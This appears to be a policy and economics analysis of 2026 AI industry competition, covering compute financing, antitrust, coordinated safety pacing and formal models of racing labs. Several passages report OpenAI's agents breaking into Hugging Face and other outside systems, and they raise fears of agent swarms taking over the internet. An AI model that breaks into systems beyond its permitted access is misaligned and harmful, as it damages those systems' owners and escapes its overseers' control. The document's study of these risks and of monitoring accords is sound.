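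Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, has gone further than Amazon. It leases $161.2 billion of equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as IOUs. The IOUs carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom can record a customer for its equipment long before it is paid, which is closer than Amazon's deal to what critics mean by circular financing.

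### SpaceX and its landlord business

SpaceX rents computing power to at least three competing developers, the first of which was Anthropic. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting the Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites, because of delays in the links and mismatched chips, and rented the whole facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had this capacity to spare because it couldn't make good use of it for Grok.

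By October, Anthropic had agreed to take enough computing capacity from SpaceX to bring its bill to about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $30 billion in total, or $8,400 per chip per month. Reflection AI, a much smaller lab and a member of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026).

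*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that SpaceX was making more than half its money from Anthropic and Google. Musk had told engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, had pushed aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, and had warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI. Every chip SpaceX uses for Grok now costs it the rent a competitor would have paid. Stronger demand for computing from the leader therefore makes it more expensive for a company like SpaceX to keep competing with the leader.

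Unlike the signatories of open letters, SpaceX can hurt Anthropic by canceling its contracts. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first fixed periods end in January and March 2027. The contracts would cost $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in an average month of the third quarter, so losing them suddenly would be painful.

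Musk's threat would be more credible if someone else wanted the chips, and he says Google does. But *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) notes that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year to make trouble for Anthropic, and it would need another customer ready to take Anthropic's place. SpaceX might also cancel because Grok had improved enough to need the capacity, which would be hard to distinguish from an attempt to balance against Anthropic.

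Other companies may follow. The Information reported that Mark Zuckerberg was increasingly interested in renting out Meta's excess servers, while Anthropic was moving to develop its own server chips. If both happened, Anthropic would have more suppliers to choose from and would depend less on any one of them.

### How a stake changes the motive to fight

In the earlier example of raising rivals' costs, a new rule cut the leader's profit by $549 and raised the follower's by $129. If the follower owned 13.7% of the leader, as Google does of Anthropic, it would lose $75 on its shares and gain only $54 overall. With a stake of about 23%, it would gain nothing. Amazon would own slightly more than that share of Anthropic if it converted all its notes.

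Owning a stake in the leader also weakens ordinary competition. Without a stake, the follower sells 20 units and the price is $45. With a 13.7% share of the leader's profit, the follower does best by selling fewer than 17 units. The price then rises to about $46.70, and the leader sells more. This can happen even if the shares are non-voting, because the follower doesn't need a vote in the leader to cut its own sales.

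It's hard to tell whether Google has done that. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, Google's share of metered business spending more than halved between 2025 and September 2026, but that could just mean that programmers preferred Claude. Google also has its main business, web search, to protect, and no stake in Anthropic could make up for losing it to chatbots and agents. The example leaves out that threat, so it probably overstates how far ownership softens Google's rivalry.

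For other suppliers the contract matters more than any shares. Cape Fear Advisors compared what Anthropic has agreed to pay each of them in a year with that supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Broadcom and Akamai | About 39% each |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | About 2,300% |

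Nscale, a young data-centre company, and SpaceX would suffer badly if Anthropic shrank, but the lost revenue would barely affect the three big cloud providers. Those three have the most freedom to act against Anthropic, though Amazon and Google also have the most money at stake in its shares.

Amazon and Google's behaviour in 2026 fits this fairly well. Both signed the July letter on open models, and Amazon later joined Nvidia's security alliance, but neither clearly took customers or computing power from Anthropic. Their stakes in Anthropic didn't stop them from joining these campaigns, but may have kept them from going further. Nvidia, which led both campaigns, is also a shareholder, but it earns far more from selling chips to the whole industry than it could from its stake.

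### What competition authorities found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity or a share of revenue, and various rights to be consulted, to control some decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud.

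The staff thought this could make it expensive for a lab to change cloud providers, give the investor sensitive technical and business information, and make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers. They described these as areas to watch and did not find that any partnership had broken the law. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to the discussion of possible harms. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

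Anthropic's filing, almost two years later, allows a partial check of the staff's claims. The staff were half right about lock-in. Claude now runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which Anthropic says it manages as "a single, fungible pool", so the technical barriers to moving work between suppliers have probably fallen. But the contractual barriers have risen, with minimum payments to three clouds now totalling $276.2 billion.

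The concern about information now looks stronger. Google can defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's depends on capacity milestones. An investor can't apply terms like these without knowing how the lab is doing and what it plans to build. Anthropic blacked out the targets, the capacity figures and the chip prices in its public documents, so Google, which sells a competing model, knows numbers that OpenAI doesn't. Outsiders can't inspect the internal barriers that determine whether anyone working on Gemini sees those numbers.

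In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and worried that these firms could use them to shape the market. It then reviewed five partnerships under merger law and didn't block any.

| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024, outside merger law | Microsoft had too little influence over Mistral |
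| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024, a merger but cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, outside merger law | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, outside merger law | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, outside merger law | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not gained control |

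Four of these decisions were about whether the CMA had the power to investigate, so they provide little evidence on whether the partnerships harm competition. The CMA would find it hard to repeat its reasoning on Amazon today, because Anthropic's British sales are almost certainly far above the threshold. But it would still have to show that Amazon influences a company in which Amazon has no ordinary voting rights.

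In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and licensed the start-up's technology without buying the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that hiring a team and acquiring its know-how could count as a merger. Companies can therefore no longer count on avoiding British merger review by hiring a challenger's staff instead of buying it.

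American authorities came closest to breaking one of these ties in the case over Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, partly to free Anthropic from Google. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

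Regulators have since paid more attention to the cloud businesses themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under its stricter rules for digital "gatekeepers". Those rules could make it easier to switch cloud providers, but they wouldn't affect the shareholdings.

### Do the leader's gains starve other labs?

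These partnerships can keep a challenger alive, as they did for Anthropic when it was far behind OpenAI. Some of the same investors have since backed OpenAI, the company Anthropic overtook. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion. Amazon now has about $248 billion of contracts with the two labs, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), so more than half must come from OpenAI. A supplier with two big customers has good reason to keep both in business, since a single surviving lab could bargain much harder.

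This arrangement exposes each lab to the other's financial trouble. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain little when one takes a customer from the other. If one lab failed to pay its suppliers, they would lose revenue and write down their shares in it, and they might then have less to spend on the other lab. A few large companies would absorb the first losses, which may be safer than leaving them with small lenders, but less diversified suppliers such as Nscale could fail.

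Smaller labs benefit much less. AIStockWire's tracker of public computing contracts lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Buyers other than OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta account for about $30 billion, or 2% of the total. The tracker overstates the gap, since Google mostly builds its own data centres and small labs seldom announce what they rent. Still, a company that wants a large block of chips in 2027 has to compete with buyers who reserved theirs years ahead and promised to pay whether they used them or not.

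Reflection AI rents computing power from SpaceX for about a twentieth of Anthropic's monthly bill. Nvidia invested in Reflection and made the chips it rents. A small lab can evidently get computing power when a large supplier wants it to exist, which gives that supplier influence over which challengers survive.

OpenAI's position since Anthropic's listing is a more direct test of whether one lab's success takes money away from the rest. Pejic thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", meaning it might have to sell shares at a lower valuation than its last one. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, although their accounts differ. An investor who can buy Anthropic shares on the stock market would want a steep discount to buy OpenAI shares instead.

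Alongside Anthropic's listing, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting shares. Most of these companies also sell to OpenAI, but as investors they are bandwagoning by putting money into the leader.

Most of OpenAI's trouble seems to come from its own costs, though. Its losses would put off investors even if Anthropic had stayed private. OpenAI had lowered its target and had not completed a sale, but it was still seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, two and a half times what investors had accepted in October 2025. It did not seem cut off from capital. A successful listing can also help the next lab by giving investors a price to compare it with. Anthropic's shares fell to about $82 in late November and passed $110 on 1 December, and OpenAI would find it easier to list with Anthropic trading at $110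 than at $82.

Little more than two weeks of trading is too short to settle the question. If Anthropic is using up the money available to AI labs, then as it raises more, even labs with steady results should have to accept lower valuations or pay more to borrow, with smaller labs affected first. If investors are only reacting to losses, OpenAI's financing terms should improve when its costs fall, however well Anthropic is doing.

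## Do alliances among rivals help or harm safety commitments?

A leading lab can pause work on a dangerous model for about as long as its lead without falling behind. If it is nine months ahead of its nearest follower, it can spend six months on safety and still be in front. If two followers pool their chips and research and cut that lead to two months, the same pause would leave the leader four months behind. An alliance of followers can therefore make a careful leader less willing to pause, even if no member of the alliance objects to safety work.

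An alliance that includes the leader can instead make safety commitments easier to keep. If every lab near the frontier pauses for six months, the leader keeps its lead and no lab loses customers by being careful. But this works only if each lab believes the others have paused.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone in February 2026. In September its chief executive proposed that the leading labs slow down together.

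### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording was slightly softer than most news reports suggested. Anthropic wrote that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

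Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

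Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials didn't clearly show that it was high. The federal government had done little on safety. And one company might not be able to provide some of the safeguards that the most capable models would need. According to a RAND report, security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

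The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It also promises to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. It has adopted further commitments meant to keep it in line with the stricter industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them, which is in effect a standing offer to join an alliance on safety.

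Critics thought this was too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that such promises from any lab were worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one of the company's board members defended responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when a company would rather keep going, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

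Anthropic's argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI remained one of the leading labs, so a lab can evidently pause for a while without an agreement. Pausing for a year while competitors released new models every few months would be a much greater sacrifice.

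Alliances among followers probably had little to do with the decision. Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition three weeks after the new policy took effect, and the campaign for open models began in July. Kaplan complained about competitors in general, each of which was racing on its own. The case is good evidence that competition weakens promises to pause, but not that alliances against the leader do.

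### The push for a joint slowdown

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and it warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

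In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared rapid AI self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

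Signing didn't commit the employees' companies to anything. But the statement was more than a staff protest, because OpenAI had helped write it, according to Altman. He told reporters that he had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Earlier in the year, he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would continue. In the essay, he wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

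Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

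- Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

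Only the second step would be an alliance among competitors to slow down, and Amodei did not commit Anthropic to any particular speed in the meantime.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each replied in agreement the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. (Within a week, four subscribers sued the four companies over what they described as an illegal deal to slow down.)

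### Zuckerberg's refusal and the safety talks

Mark Zuckerberg declined to join. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, reports that he cited liability and competition, grounds that closely matched those in the subscribers' lawsuit. The subscribers argued that customers lose when the main competitors agree to improve their products more slowly than they would if they competed. This is a serious objection to pacing, and people who believe AI is dangerous can still hold it.

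Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to refuse. Meta was behind on most measures of model sales, and a company that agrees to slow down while behind may stay behind. But Musk's AI business was behind too, and he supported the proposal. Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal either, although Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, defended the industry's new caution as responsible and said the industry should not build something it can't control.

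Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this to the aviation industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Labs could learn from one another's incidents as airlines learn from one another's accidents. But the comparison fits agreements to limit AI development less well, because airlines don't ask each other to fly fewer planes.

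Government help looked unlikely. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why company leaders would want rules that, if strongly implemented, would bankrupt them. Kitson reported that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of the year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for four layers of protection:

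- Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

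Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility.

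The outside auditor and the board committee could matter. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore a board committee that heard such warnings directly.

Zuckerberg's signature suggests that the accord does little to limit the speed of development. Less than three weeks after refusing to join the pacing effort, he told the White House meeting that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Every major American developer of frontier models could sign the accord because it did not require any of them to slow down.

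| Initiative in 2026 | Who took part | What it commits them to | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | Anthropic | Risk reports, public goals and safety efforts at least equal to competitors' | No fixed limit |
| Employee statement, July | More than 1,200 employees | Nothing; it asks the US government to act | None |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic | Continuing access for outside evaluators | Proposed, not adopted |
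| Replies to the essay, 12 September | Altman, Musk, Hassabis | Nothing specific | None |
| Safety talks, made public in September | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | No binding terms announced by Lehane | None announced |
| White House accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Four layers of controls and regular meetings, with no penalties | None |

Access for outside evaluators has made the most progress since then. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

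OpenAI thus followed a commitment that Anthropic had made alone. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted frameworks broadly similar to its first policy within a few months of its release in 2023. Competitors seem willing to copy a safety measure that barely slows them down. The promise to pause would have slowed development more, and Anthropic itself abandoned it.

### A model of three racing labs

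Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to calculate how much a joint slowdown would achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. It uses a fixed share, normally 5%, for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A lab that does more capabilities research finishes sooner, but its models are more dangerous because safety researchers have had less time to learn. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

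Lab n's expected payoff is

Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where H is the danger that has built up across the industry (an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe). The second lowers the payoff the longer the lab takes to finish, where Tₙ is the number of months it takes and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. In the third, Π is a commercial prize that only one lab wins, pₙ is lab n's chance of winning it, and B is what each surviving lab is worth without the prize. Gan sets the prize at three times B, so it is half of the industry's total value.

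The chance of winning depends on who is ahead:

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃)).

With κ at 0.075, a lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three finish together.

These equations show why each lab goes faster than all three would like. If a lab waits one more month, it loses 0.25% of its payoff because the money comes later and about 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse, or 2.75% in total. One lab's delay also removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would. So a lab deciding alone waits only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If one rule covers all the labs, no lab's odds of winning change, and waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by at least 0.25%.

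| Case | Computing spent on safety | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 5% | 50% | 75.0% |
| All three race, with more safety research | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab almost stops | 5% | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 5% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
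| Common rule, with more safety research | 25% | Not reported | 4.1% |

The 75.0% in the first row and the 18-month length of a full-speed takeoff are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend half their computing on capability research.

The second row shows what happens if an agreement raises every lab's safety spending to 25% but does not limit speed. Safety knowledge then grows about 1.6 times as fast. If labs kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations would give a risk of roughly 46%. But because development is now safer, each lab benefits from going faster and raises capability research to 75%, the most the safety requirement allows. That increases the risk to 53.6%, cancelling about a quarter of the improvement.

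A common rule on speed lowers the risk far more, from 75% to 5.8% without any extra safety spending, and to 4.1% if the safety share also rises to 25%. The White House accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so in Gan's model it can reduce risk only to the extent that its audits lead to more or better safety research.

### What the figures depend on

The 5.8% and 4.1% figures come from scenarios in which capability research nearly stops. Under the common rule with 5% safety spending, labs devote 0.06% of their computing to capability research, and the takeoff lasts 69 months. They finish only because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which multiplies it almost 3,000 times over that period. Amodei's request for an "extra year or two" is much milder. It is closer to the rule that allows at most 12 months of delay, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

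Gan's results also depend heavily on the starting risk. When Gan sets the starting risk at 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though for somewhat different questions. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race at the speed Gan assumed.

Delay is so valuable in the model because safety research advances as time passes, and half of its normal progress requires no dedicated computing. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff and leaves out foreign competitors. Labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so a long delay costs them less than it would in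 practice. These assumptions mostly favour coordination.

The calibration also fails if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls within fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is riskier, and labs can sometimes reduce the danger by getting through the period quickly.

Gan's model only partly supports Anthropic's February argument. If one lab almost stops, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every lab. A lone pause is therefore much weaker than a common rule, but it still lowers the risk. Anthropic feared that a pause could raise the risk if a careful lab dropped out and left less careful ones in front. That can't be tested in the model, because all its labs are equally careful. The model also assumes that the lab that stops keeps doing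 safety research.

For the same reason, it can't show directly what happens when followers combine against a leader. It does show that the risk rises with the number of serious competitors, from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. An alliance that merged two frontier labs could therefore slow the race, while one that turned a struggling lab into a serious contender would speed it up. Nvidia's support for new model makers looks more like the second kind, though none of them has reached the frontier yet.

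Complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule does. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. This doesn't show that Nvidia's open-model campaign is slowing the race, because companies release weights some time after training a model and keep much of their research private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also keep their best models closed. Foreign labs would also learn from anything published.

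### When each lab can watch the other

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down fails because each lab would gain by breaking it. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by letting firms respond to each other. Their model has two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only once the more advanced firm passes that level, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further beyond it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

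Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both gain if they advance together. Suppose profits grow by 8% a year when both race and by 4% when both advance only as fast as safety allows. Two firms that start at the safe level then earn more by keeping to the safe pace than by racing forever if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is above about 4%.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its strategy even if the other kept racing. In between, either racing or pacing (holding back) can be an equilibrium, because each firm races if it expects its rival to race and holds back if it expects its rival to hold back. Faster progress in safety and greater patience both make pacing easier.

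Public statements and regular meetings could help in that middle range, even without penalties, because they might change what each company expects of the others. Gan's model can't show this effect, since its labs choose their speed once and can't react. Real labs can react to a competitor's releases but know much less about the models it has not released.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm is more tempted to break an agreement if it can build up a lead for several months before its rival notices. Evaluators inside the labs could shorten that delay if they reported on unreleased models in time and other labs could see their findings. The accord requires outside audits but doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so signatories may learn little about whether their competitors are complying.

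Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that strong followers don't always make a race more dangerous. In the pacing pattern they study, the firm behind always races, while the leader goes some distance beyond the safe level and then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. The follower adds no danger while it catches up, because the risk depends only on the most advanced model. Once it has caught up, the two may pause together if they are not too far beyond the safe level. In Gan's model, by contrast, every lab's research adds danger, whoever is ahead. A follower probably adds less risk when it repeats what the leader has already done safely, and more when it releases similar models with weaker safeguards.

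Neither model shows that companies will cooperate in practice. In Intelligence Rising, agreements to slow down were rare and often failed, even though the players could talk to each other.

### Do safety rules protect the leader?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established AI companies and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a narrower concern about Amodei's plan, which Amodei published when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and thinks regulation can change companies' incentives. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and doesn't want Amodei to have so much power over how it does so.

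Who gains from pacing depends on the kind of rule, and supporters can reply that rules on the most capable models bind the leader first. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, and the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in July would exempt less capable models.

Fixed costs tend to favour the leader, because outside evaluators, auditors and compliance staff cost roughly the same whether a lab earns $17 billion a quarter or much less. In the earlier example of two competing labs, a rule that raised both labs' costs by the same amount per unit cut the follower's profit by 44% and the leader's by 27%.

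A ceiling on capability would bind the leader most, as its supporters say. If no lab may build a model more powerful than today's best until researchers can show that it is safe, the leader has to wait while its followers catch up.

A limit on the rate of progress hurts followers by lengthening the time they need to reach the leader's present position. Suppose a follower is six months behind and a rule halves everyone's speed. The follower now needs twelve months to get there. Under Gan's formula for the prize, this longer delay would raise the leader's odds against the follower from about 1.6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure the other labs, but the phrase also supports the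 critics' suspicion that the companies' ranking would stay much the same.

The timing also looks suspicious. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it was still behind OpenAI in revenue and valuation, and Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down after it had passed OpenAI on both. But Altman was also calling for pacing by July, when OpenAI was behind, and the faster progress and the break-in that Amodei cited had happened by then. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Anthropic's proposal even though Anthropic was ahead of them by several measures. They would have had good reason to object if they had expected pacing mainly to protect Anthropic.

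The support of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI is less reassuring for smaller companies, because all three are also established firms that might gain from rules that made it harder for a new lab to reach the frontier. Reflection AI or Mistral would be a better judge of that danger than Altman. An exemption for less capable models protects a small lab only until it builds a model good enough to compete.

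Critics who fear entrenchment think strong regulation would keep the leading companies on top, while Trump thought it would drive them out of business. A rule could do either, depending on how strict it is and who has to pay for it. Anthropic could weaken the charge of entrenchment by supporting a ceiling that let its followers catch up while it waited. Amodei has committed the company to evaluators, which it can easily afford, but not to such a ceiling.

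## When does cooperation between rival labs break antitrust law?

In Gan's model, a common limit on development speed reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than extra safety spending does. Such a limit is also the kind of cooperation most likely to break American antitrust law. Labs can share an open model, sign a joint petition or share a list of software flaws with much less legal risk.

### What Section 1 forbids

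Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, the ban would cover most business contracts. For example, a chipmaker that promises its output to one lab can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues under it must show that separate companies made an agreement and that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition. A company acting alone can't violate Section 1, but a monopolist acting alone can violate Section 2, which was the basis of most of the case against Microsoft.

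Labs can have an agreement under antitrust law without signing anything. Courts look for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which they can infer from behaviour. But companies are allowed to watch their competitors and copy them. If one lab cuts its prices and another follows the next morning for fear of losing customers, they haven't made an agreement.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, are illegal outright ("per se"). The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement did harm, and the defendants can't justify it by its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply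 that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, so the judge's choice of test can decide the case.

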